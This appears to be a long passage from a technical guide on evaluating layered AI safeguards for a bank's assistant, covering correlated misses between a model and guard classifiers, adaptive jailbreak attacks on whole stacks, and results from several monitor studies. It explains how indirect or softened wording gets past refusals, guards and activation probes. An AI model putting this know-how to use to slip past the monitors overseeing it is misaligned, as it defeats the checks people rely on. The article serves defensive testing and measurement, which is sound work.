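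Engineers estimate β from failure records, or from checklists of what the components share. A bank with a new stack has few records, so its first estimate would be little more than a guess.

The beta factor is less suitable for misjudged requests because it assumes that the components are alike. For the two classifiers, which fail rarely and equally often, φ is 0.099, almost the same as β. But in the earlier table, 68 requests get past both the model and the classifier. These are 68% of the model's misses and 34% of the classifier's, so no single β describes both layers.

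### When chemical engineers allow multiplication

Chemical plants also rely on several safeguards, and their engineers have rules for deciding when to multiply. In layers-of-protection analysis, they take one accident scenario at a time and multiply the frequency of its cause by the probability that each safeguard fails. According to AIChE's *LOPA*, a summary from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it meets these conditions:

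- It actually prevents the harm when it works as designed.
- It is independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers' components.
- Someone can audit it.

Suppose a temperature sensor fails once every ten years, causing a tank to overheat. An alarm fails to prompt the operator 10% of the time, and a relief valve fails 1% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives one accident every 10,000 years. But if the alarm relies on the same sensor, it doesn't count as a layer, and the estimate becomes one every 1,000 years.

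Even when engineers follow the rules, the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude, according to Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle*. The consultancy Primatech warns that misjudging which safeguards qualify is a common mistake, and that a safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another.

The bank's refusals illustrate that last point. They might count as a layer against a plain request for a forged payslip, but not against a jailbreak, because the event that starts the accident is then a text written to defeat them. A classifier built from the bank's own model, as gpt-oss-safeguard was from gpt-oss, would fail the test of separate components. Until the bank had measured the overlap, a cautious engineer would credit only the better of the two layers and assume the 10% ceiling.

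These rules mainly detect shared parts and shared causes. The layers in the payslip example could pass every check and still let 78 requests through, because the same requests are hard for each layer. Taking one scenario at a time also helps here. If the bank multiplies separately for plain and hard requests and then adds the results, it gets the correct 7.8%.

### When an attacker chooses the requests

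Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability has a place in security. Some security specialists disagree because, unlike a broken sensor in a plant, a fraudster deliberately looks for weaknesses in a bank's safeguards. But although attackers may know exactly what they plan to do, the defender does not know which attack will come next, and probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty.

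They apply the covariance formula to intrusion detectors, programs that watch for attacks on computer systems. The formula's result depends on how often each type of attack occurs, which attackers control. If fraudsters notice that polite requests work better, they will send more of them. The following table shows how many of the bank's 1,000 harmful requests would then get past both the model and a classifier.

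| Share of hard requests | With the original classifier | With the complementary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78 | 6 |
| 50% | 378 | 10 |
| 100% | 754 | 16 |

The layers are the same in every row, and only the requests change. In the last row, φ is zero for both classifiers because all the requests are equally hard. A correlation of zero therefore does not prove that a stack is safe.

With the complementary classifier, fraudsters gain little by changing their approach. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since an average miss rate holds only for one mix of attacks.

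The bank can also use separate measurements to set an upper limit on the joint miss rate without assuming the layers are independent. Within each type of request, the two layers together cannot miss more than the better layer misses alone. The model misses 2% of plain requests and the complementary classifier misses 2% of hard ones, so at most 2% of requests can get past both, whatever the mix. With the original classifier, the model is the better layer for both types, so the limit is 10% at the original mix and 82% if every request is hard.

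This limit covers only the types of request that the bank has measured, and a fraudster may invent another. Intruders who discover a security hole may also exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, as Littlewood and Strigini note. If one wording gets past both layers, the next thousand requests may all be variations on it, and a joint miss rate measured on last month's traffic would be of little use in predicting how many get through.

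The extra effort a second layer requires of an attacker also matters. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of several servers with different passwords. An attacker who has to guess every password needs several times the effort of breaking into one server, but one who finds a flaw common to all the servers needs hardly any more. Similarly, a classifier added as a second layer makes little extra work for a fraudster if wording that gets past the model usually gets past the classifier too.

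### How many layers a stack is worth

It is hard to compare stacks by φ, since its maximum depends on the miss rates. Yang, who found that pairs of AI judges were worth only about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, proposes a measure called the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

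n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the bank, g = √(0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 14.1%.

| Bank's two layers | Joint miss rate | φ | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 10% | 0.67 | 1.18 |
| Plain and hard requests, original classifier | 7.8% | 0.48 | 1.31 |
| φ of 0.4 | 6.8% | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| Independence | 2% | 0 | 2.00 |
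| Plain and hard requests, complementary classifier | 0.56% | −0.12 | 2.65 |

The lowest possible n can be above 1, because n is measured in typical layers and the stack is always at least as good as its better layer, even with complete overlap. This floor is ln(lowest miss rate) ÷ ln(g), or about 1.2 for the bank. The original classifier's score of 1.3 is therefore worse than it looks, since it lies only 16% of the way from complete overlap to independence. Yang reports the floor beside every result for this reason.

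A stack can have a high n and still be unsafe. When every request is hard, the bank's original stack has an n of exactly 2, even though three-quarters of harmful requests get through. Any report of n therefore has to include the joint miss rate.

A small test may also find no request that gets past both layers, in which case the formula gives no value for n. The bank can still calculate a lower limit. If none of 100 harmful test requests gets through, the true joint miss rate could be as high as about 3%. With the bank's miss rates, that means n is at least 1.8 layers.

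The formula for n works for any number of layers, but the bank cannot calculate the joint miss rate of three layers from the φ of each pair. Suppose three layers each miss 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and every pair misses 10 together, as independence predicts. If those are the same 10 requests for every pair, all 10 get past the whole stack, but if they are different requests for each pair, none do. Multiplying the three miss rates predicts 1. Eckhardt and Lee had a similar doubt about earlier models that relied on a single correlation figure. With three or more layers, the bank has to run the same requests through all of them and count how many get past every one.

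## Checking whether classifiers catch what the model answers

A guard classifier adds protection only on harmful requests that the model would answer, so the bank should measure the classifier's recall on those requests. In the earlier example with a φ of 0.4, recall was 32% on those requests, compared with 80% on all harmful requests.

The bank has to find these requests with its own model, because different models fail on different requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Of these prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. If a bank runs Gemma, a guard's recall on the requests that Llama answers is therefore a poor guide to its recall on the requests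 that the bank's own model answers.

Someone also has to read the answers, because checking only for refusal phrases overstates how often the model gives harmful help. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, counted a prompt as answered if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. An audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. A bank that relied on phrase matching would mostly measure how well its classifier catches requests the model had in effect declined.

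Answered requests can also be scarce. If the bank's model answers 10% of harmful requests, staff need about 500 harmful requests to find 50 answered ones. If the classifier then catches 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 67% to 89%.

### DeepSeek's test of its own safeguards

DeepSeek tested its reasoning model R1 with and without the risk control system it recommends to deployers. The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the system. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If one matches, another DeepSeek model, V3, reads the question and answer together and checks them against eleven written rules. The system can then retract the answer.

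For the test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. It attached these questions at random to 2,232 jailbreak templates. An AI judge labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection.

| | Unsafe, R1 alone | Unsafe, with the system | Unsafe answers stopped | Rejections, R1 alone | Rejections, with the system |
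|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions as written | 25.2% | 8.5% | 66% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Questions in jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 95% | 1.9% | 87.3% |

The fourth column is close to the number the bank needs, because it counts only cases where the model had already given an unsafe answer. The system stopped about two thirds of these answers on the original questions and 95% on the jailbreaks.

It also removed some acceptable answers. The share of responses that were neither unsafe nor rejections fell from 69.2% to 64.2% on the original questions and from 12.2% to 8.4% on the jailbreaks. Since every question in the test was about something risky, these figures don't show how often the system would retract an answer to an ordinary customer.

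V3 did well as a reviewer despite sharing a base model with R1. It did well even on its own answers, stopping 70% of the unsafe ones on the original questions and 94% on the jailbreaks. A model can apparently recognise a harmful answer it has just written, because checking a finished answer against a list of rules is a different task from deciding how to respond. DeepSeek did not try an unrelated reviewer, which might have done better still.

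The keyword list may be a weaker part of the system than V3, because V3 reviews only the conversations that the list flags. The system stopped 77% of R1's unsafe answers about illegal activity but only 54% of those involving discrimination, possibly because keywords are better at identifying crimes than prejudice. DeepSeek's report doesn't separate the answers that V3 misjudged from those it never reviewed. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* measured a similar problem in 2026, using the harmfulness rating of each prompt to decide whether to review the answer. This sent 77% of the harmful answers for review but missed all 32 that came from prompts rated harmless.

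DeepSeek's jailbreak result also applies to a fixed set of texts. The templates were attached to the original questions, so the software could normally still find any keywords in them. Nobody rewrote blocked requests, as a determined attacker would. The 95% is good evidence about jailbreaks like those in the collection, but it doesn't show how the system would handle new ones.

### Karne's test of indirect requests

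Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested safeguards on requests that differed in how openly they stated their aim. Karne used a language model to produce indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, with all three versions asking for the same thing. Two people checked a sample of 100 and agreed that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of cases. They usually identified the indirect version, but often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt ones.

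Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted the version as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version.

Answers to softer requests may be less harmful, so Karne had two automatic graders compare the answers with the original requests. Both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of 200 sampled answers harmful.

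Karne then tested seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text guards, which read only the request. Two were activation probes, which read Gemma's internal state, and the seventh was Latent Guard, which compares that state with its averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages. The first two columns of figures below cover the indirect versions, and the last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when softened.

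| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Passed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, though the difference was small for gpt-oss-safeguard. The monitors looked excellent on blunt requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of them, but Gemma would have refused almost all of those anyway.

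The problem is also easy to miss with a common benchmark measure. WildGuard scores a random indirect harmful request above a random harmless message 96% of the time. Yet it missed 53% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, because a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold above the scores of 99% of harmless messages.

Directness plays the same role here as difficulty did in the earlier example of plain and hard requests. If a third of harmful requests came at each level of directness, Gemma would answer 22% of them and WildGuard would miss 20%. Multiplying those rates predicts that about 4% get past both, but Karne's figures imply about 10%. Real requests may be blunter, and Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 in their original wording. But people whose blunt requests fail have a reason to try softer ones.

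The result matters for the bank because Gemma answered 69% of the indirect requests about fraud and other non-violent crime, the largest share of any of the eight categories. In every category, the four text guards taken together had lower recall on the requests Gemma answered, which helps rule out the explanation that Gemma merely answered the milder types of request.

Classifiers with looser thresholds catch more of these requests, but they also flag many more harmless ones. At a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard passed only 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, while Llama Guard 3 still passed 272. At that rate, a classifier on the bank's traffic would flag 99,900 harmless requests a month.

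The results also depend on the choice of harmless messages. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of ordinary chats, WildGuard passed 258 of the 344 and Qwen3Guard passed 330.

### Why the two results differ

DeepSeek's system stopped 95% of unsafe answers to jailbreaks, while the best of Karne's text guards caught 55% of indirect requests that were answered. One difference is that V3 also checks the answer, which can be openly harmful even when the request is indirect.

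However, a filter that reads the model's answers does not necessarily catch more. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, put the same commercial filter in different places around a model and had people label the results of 1,250 conversations. Without a filter, the model gave 46 harmful answers.

| Filter reads | Harmful answers shown | Conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
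| Requests | 16 | 49.8% |
| Answers | 30 | 9.6% |
| Both | 12 | 52.1% |

The check that read requests let fewer harmful answers through, but only by blocking half of all conversations. The benchmark deliberately included many harmful prompts, most of which the model would have handled safely by itself. The two checks missed somewhat different answers. If they had failed independently, about 10 harmful answers would have got past both, close to the 12 that did, although 46 cases are too few to measure the overlap precisely.

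The main benefit of having a classifier read the answer as well as the prompt may be fewer false alarms. In the test by Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, WildGuard caught 84% of the cases that ended in a harmful answer when it read only the prompt, but just 6% of its flags were correct. When it read the answer too, it caught 74%, and 50% of its flags were correct. With fewer false alarms, a deployer could lower the threshold to catch more of the harmful answers.

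The choice of test requests probably explains more of the gap. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put an input check in front of a model and tested it on 720 harmful prompts, most of them from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions. The number of answered prompts fell from 527 to 17, a reduction of 97%. That is slightly better than DeepSeek's result on jailbreaks, even though this check screened only prompts. The check also raised refusals of harmless prompts with alarming wording from 3 to 27 out of 250.

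The strength of the model's refusals also affects the comparison. R1 on its own gave unsafe answers to 86% of the jailbreaks, presumably including many that any reviewer would recognise. Gemma refused nearly all the blunt requests, which left the guards with the hard ones. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests instead of 340. All four text guards then passed a slightly smaller share of the requests that the model answered only when they were softened, with Qwen3Guard passing 62% instead of 71%. A classifier can therefore score better on answered requests because it protects a model that refuses less, so the bank should always report this recall together with the joint miss rate.

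Finally, Karne held every monitor to a 1% false positive rate on ordinary messages, whereas DeepSeek reports no false positive rate. Karne's figures are more relevant to a bank whose model already refuses blunt requests, but they probably overstate how much would get through a stack that also checks answers.

### Why the model and the guards miss the same requests

Karne's explanation is that both the model and the guards treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To look for this inside Gemma, Karne compared the model's average activations on known harmful requests with those on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Karne used a request's position along it as a "harm reading", measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary messages.

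The reading averaged 3.1 for indirect requests that Gemma refused and 1.2 for those it answered. When Gemma refused a blunt request but answered a softer wording of it, the reading fell by 3.8 on average, even though the request was for the same thing. Latent Guard's threshold is 2.1 on this scale, so it flags most of what Gemma refuses and passes most of what Gemma answers. Qwen3Guard's internal reading fell in the same way.

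This is a problem for activation probes, which seem to offer an independent check because they can read information the model doesn't write down. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested such probes on 15 models, using harmful prompts that earlier researchers had reworded to seem more acceptable. The models refused 32% of these prompts. At the same false positive rate, Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the activations at the end of the user's request. Reading them just before the reply raised this to 44%, but the signal there closely followed whether the model would refuse. A probe that mainly detects a coming refusal can't catch a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse.

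Karne also changed the activations inside Qwen3Guard to test whether directness alone could alter its verdict. Karne took the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests and added it to the activations for indirect requests, without changing any text. Qwen3Guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. It flagged 91% when Karne added half of the average difference and 100% when Karne added all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

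When Karne calculated the difference between blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests and added that instead, the guard flagged 96%. Bluntness alone, learned from harmless text, was enough to change the verdict. Karne cautions that this was one experiment on one guard, and regards the result as consistent with the explanation but not proof of it.

Other work suggests that the weakness is narrower than a general sensitivity to wording. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards on instructions with typos, style changes and human paraphrases. None of the general-purpose guards changed its verdicts by more than 1.4 percentage points beyond a control. Translation had larger effects. Typos, style changes and paraphrases like these probably leave the aim of a request as clear as before, so a guard can handle them well and still fail when the aim is only implied.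 A bank that tests its classifier on paraphrases should check that some of them are less direct than the original requests.

### Adding a second guard at the same false positive rate

Two guards will always catch at least as much as one if the bank keeps both thresholds the same and blocks whatever either guard flags. They will also flag more harmless requests, so a fair comparison has to hold the total false positive rate constant.

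Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. With each monitor at its 1% threshold, the best pair passed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But that pair flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. On the bank's traffic, the extra 0.8 points would mean about 8,000 more harmless requests flagged each month. With its threshold loosened to 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone passed 116, close to the pair's 108. The remaining difference means little, since gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests.

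When Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless messages in total, the best pair let through 163 requests, and all seven monitors together let through 184. Neither beat the best single guard. Averaging two monitors' scores, instead of acting when either one flags a request, helped only with WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which together let through 133.

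Karne concludes that the monitors share a blind spot because 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict. But the excess was often small. For the best pair, independence predicted 149 shared misses, and there were 163. The guards' failures on these 344 requests were therefore close to independent, and the pairs failed to help mainly because each guard needed a stricter threshold to offset the other's false positives. In the earlier example, the layers also failed independently when every request was hard, and most requests still got through.

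A bank considering a second guard should therefore also measure what it would gain by loosening its current guard's threshold. The second guard is worth adding only if it catches more at the same total false positive rate, or if it does something different, such as screening the model's answers.

### Retraining a guard on varied wording

If guards rely on bluntness because of their training examples, better examples might correct this. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary messages. The last column shows average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests.

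| Training examples | Answered indirect requests caught | Harmless requests flagged, indirect wording | Harmless requests flagged, alarming words | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
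| The same, plus harmless requests from a public over-refusal benchmark | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels, plus harmless ones with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on all three versions of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Every indirect example in its training data had been harmful, so it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of these false positives and left recall at 89%.

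The remaining problem is false positives on harmless requests that contain alarming words. The retrained guard flagged 9.4% of these, up from 0.4%. Adding examples from a public benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse barely reduced the false positives and wiped out the improvement on other test sets. Karne suggests that many of the benchmark's requests are indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

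The version in the last row worked better. Karne wrote the harmless but alarming-sounding requests at all three levels of directness and added a training penalty for shifting the guard's scores on harmless text away from their original values. This roughly halved the false positives, but recall on requests framed as persuasive arguments, which had risen from 8% to 36%, fell to 23%.

Harmless requests to a bank often contain alarming words, because worried customers write about fraud, theft and fake messages. Suppose 50,000 of the harmless requests each month contain such words. At the rates in the table, the original guard would flag about 200 of them, the guard with 89% recall about 4,700, and the version in the last row about 2,400. The bank could reduce these numbers by training the guard on its own customers' questions, worded in several ways, alongside harmful requests worded in the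 same ways.

*HaloGuard 2.0* applies a similar idea to a guard that reads answers. It trains the guard on harmless answers that use the vocabulary of a dangerous topic but stay at a permitted level of detail, so that the guard learns where the boundary lies instead of treating the whole topic as unsafe.

Karne's remedy also worked on Llama Guard 3, whose recall on answered indirect requests rose from 5% to 91%. Its false positive rate on alarming words rose from 1.6% to 29.6%. With the additional harmless examples and the penalty, that rate rose only to 13.3%. A deployer can't assume the side effects will be the same for every guard.

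The improvement from 24% to 89% may also be larger than a bank would see in practice. The same procedure produced the training and test requests, so the guard may have improved partly by learning the rewriting model's style. On the 24 other test sets, recall rose only from 44% to 55%. A guard's developer could retrain it this way once for all its users, but only the bank can check the result on the requests its own model answers.

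## Testing the assembled stack

The tests so far used requests written in advance. A fraudster can keep rewording a request until it gets past every layer at once. Layers can also affect one another. For example, a new system prompt changes the answers that the output classifier checks. The bank therefore has to test the whole stack as well as its parts.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

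Alotaibi and Ahmed, who supplied the formula for the joint miss rate, separate three questions about layered safeguards:

- If an attacker adapts to each layer separately, can they achieve the same harmful aims past each one?
- Do two layers fail on the same input?
- What gets past the whole system when an attacker works against all of it?

Suppose a tester at the bank has ten harmful aims, such as obtaining a forged payslip, and can word the requests freely. The tester achieves six of them against the model alone. When testing the classifier alone, the tester finds wordings that pass for the same six, so the two layers appear to duplicate each other.

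The tester then gives each of the 12 successful texts to the other layer. The classifier catches all six that worked on the model, and the model refuses all six that worked on the classifier. The layers do not fully cover each other's weaknesses, even though φ is −1 on these texts. When the tester attacks both layers together, more rewording produces texts that get past both for three of the ten aims.

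Another bank could get the same results from the separate attacks and the exchanged texts, then find that the assembled stack blocks all six aims or none of them. The separate attacks show which aims are achievable, but not whether one wording can get past both layers. The exchanged texts were each tailored to one layer, so they give little evidence of whether texts tailored to both would succeed.

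### An experiment with seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to answer all three questions for one stack. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with weak refusals, and later repeated the work with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more. They started with Vicuna because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together when the safeguards hardly ever fail.

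Two automated attackers pursued 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, with three repeats for each safeguard. One was an evolutionary search, which keeps its most promising attempts and varies them. The other was a language model that rewrote its own requests. Both adapted to the safeguard being tested. The table shows how often they succeeded against Vicuna with each safeguard alone, and how many of 100 harmless requests went unanswered.

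| Safeguard | Evolutionary search succeeded | Rewriting model succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual strings of text | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Activation probe, early in the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Activation probe, middle of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
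| Majority vote over altered copies of the request | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier, on requests and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |

An AI grader judged whether each attack had worked. It declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them from successful attacks, so Alotaibi and Ahmed passed these to a second grader. Counting them as safe would have understated the search's success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, and judged more of them harmful than the graders did, but using those labels did not change the main conclusion about pairs of safeguards.

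### Comparing safeguards with no safeguards

Even if two safeguards did nothing, an attacker would tend to achieve the same easy aims against both. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the evolutionary search three times on the undefended model. φ between two runs averaged 0.62. The φ for a pair of safeguards has to exceed that figure before anyone can attribute their shared failures to the safeguards themselves.

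None of the 21 pairs measurably exceeded the control. Five were nominally higher, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the spread of the control's three estimates (0.56 to 0.66). Even the pair of activation probes, which read the same model and learned from the same examples, was only 0.026 above the control.

Differences in difficulty between aims explained much of the association. Among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171, once the analysis allowed for how often each aim succeeded against the undefended model. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment provides little evidence that particular combinations of them were responsible.

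Papers report different figures from this study because the study has changed. Yang, for instance, describes an earlier version with a single adversary. Some searches in that version shared the same random numbers, so attacks on two inactive safeguards could follow identical paths and make the safeguards look more alike than they were.

The control is just as important for the question about shared inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 texts from the searches and gave each one to every safeguard. The filter for improbable wording and the early probe blocked none of them, so both passed on whatever the model answered. This is why the two had a φ of exactly 1, which would otherwise suggest a serious shared weakness.

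A safeguard can also block many requests without preventing harm. With Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 texts, but almost as many harmful answers got through as with no safeguard. Most of the blocked texts would not have produced harmful answers anyway. Karne found something similar with monitors and refused requests.

### What got past the whole stack

The guard classifier blocked so much of the evolutionary search that only 2% of attempts got through the full stack, too few to compare with a prediction. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also removed the classifier and attacked the other six layers.

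| Six layers without the guard classifier | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Counting only aims achieved past all six layers separately | 47% |
| Attacking the six layers together | 57% |
| Attacking the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

Adding five layers to the strongest one therefore reduced successful attacks by about 7 percentage points, less than half the 17 points predicted from the separate measurements. In four pairs that the researchers also attacked, the two layers together did no better than the stronger one alone. With Llama-2, the six layers let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted.

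Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between layers. Chance probably explains part of them too, since a search can miss an aim that it would achieve on another try. Two runs against the undefended Vicuna, each with a success rate of 74% and with a φ of 0.62 between them, would both achieve an aim this often:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%

Even with no safeguards, requiring success in two separate runs lowers the result by 7 points. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, separate attacks made the stack look safer than it was.

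The choice of adversary changed the results even more. The guard classifier let through 3% of the evolutionary search's attempts but 19% of the rewriting model's, even though the search typically tried 720 candidate texts for each aim and the rewriting model only 24. The rewriting model succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard barely reduced its success rate. The cautious system prompt did not help against the search but cut the rewriting model's success rate to 7%. A bank that tested against only one of these adversaries could easily have chosen the wrong layer to keep.

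The experiment used small, old models and single-turn conversations, so its percentages are a poor guide to a current stack. The lesson not to rely on separate tests applies more broadly. *STACK* (2025) further supports it, reporting attacks that defeated safeguard pipelines stage by stage.

### False refusals by the whole stack

Running the layers together also increased refusals of harmless requests. When the seven layers were tested separately on Vicuna, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused on its own, for a total of 83.

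If the layers had refused harmless requests independently, about 81 would have gone unanswered. Many of the layers' refusals overlapped, which should have lowered the total, but interactions between layers cancelled the reduction. The cautious system prompt changes the model's instructions and the majority vote changes the request, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

Both of the study's harmless test sets contain requests that models are prone to refuse, so the stack would refuse ordinary customers less often. Still, it answered only 2 of the 400 requests in the larger set. With Llama-2, it answered none of the 500 requests in the two sets, though Llama-2 on its own refused half of the smaller set and 88% of the larger one.

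An extra layer can block more legitimate requests even if it doesn't interact with the other layers. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) combined the saved verdicts of AI reviewers that decide whether to allow an operation. Adding a third reviewer to one pair blocked 84 more lawful requests without stopping any more forbidden ones. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a check on selected answers reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4 to 10 out of 250. Because the bank's traffic is mostly harmless, that would be a bad trade unless the seven harmful answers prevented were serious.

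Thresholds are another source of unexpected refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, but it then blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests. Thresholds can also be too lenient. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), guards with their usual thresholds caught only 8% to 22% of cases that broke written rules. Resetting the thresholds raised WildGuard's recall from 11% to 70% and Qwen3Guard's from 15% to 81%.

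### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic designed and tested the safeguards for one of its hosted models as a single system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the stack, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look innocent by itself. The researchers therefore switched to a classifier that reads the two together. In tests by human attackers, serious weaknesses fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000.

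The latest version works in two stages. An activation probe monitors every conversation as the model writes and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The probe can use a low threshold because its flags lead only to this second check. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, to decide whether to block. The system adds about 1% to the compute required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

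Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. They also paid outsiders to attack it, with rewards of up to $35,000. The attackers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, but no method worked on all eight.

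That is much stronger evidence about a complete stack than most deployers will ever have, but with only one weakness found, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, at 95% confidence. The test therefore doesn't prove that the new system is better than the version with separate classifiers, whose measured rate was 0.019. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reports that an automated attack succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers but doesn't specify which generation. Anthropic confirmed the result and added countermeasures.

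A self-hosting bank could copy parts of this design. It can train a probe on its own model, and running the probe takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier based on a small Gemma model. The bank can also check requests and answers together, and run a new stack in the background before letting it block anyone.

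Other parts are harder to copy:

- Anthropic built the larger classifier from its own closed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the bank would have to train a substitute.
- Anthropic had about 7,000 conversations from earlier human attacks for comparing probes and classifiers. A bank with a new assistant has few examples of attacks on it.
- At an assumed $100 an hour, 1,736 hours of expert testing would cost about $174,000, and the bank would need more testing after major changes.
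- Few ordinary users ask about making nerve agents, but many bank customers ask about fraud. The bank would struggle to reach a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 requests a month, while catching most harmful ones.

### A test procedure for the bank

Before testing, the bank should fix the exact version of everything it plans to run: the weights, compression, system prompt, thresholds and order of the layers. It should then run the tests in the order below, because the early ones are cheap and can show that the later ones would waste money.

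| | Run | Record | Uninformative if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model without external safeguards, on harmful and harmless requests | Each answer, and whether it is harmful | It gives almost no harmful answers, or refuses almost every harmless request |
| 2 | Each layer on the same requests and answers, with blocking switched off | Every score, the joint miss rate and φ | A layer flags nothing or everything |
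| 3 | The assembled stack on the same requests, with blocking switched on | The final result and which layer stopped the request | The test system differs from the one customers will use |
| 4 | Attacks on the undefended model and on the assembled stack, by at least two kinds of adversary, three times each | Successes, attempts and time spent | Successes are rare, or repeats differ by more than the effect |
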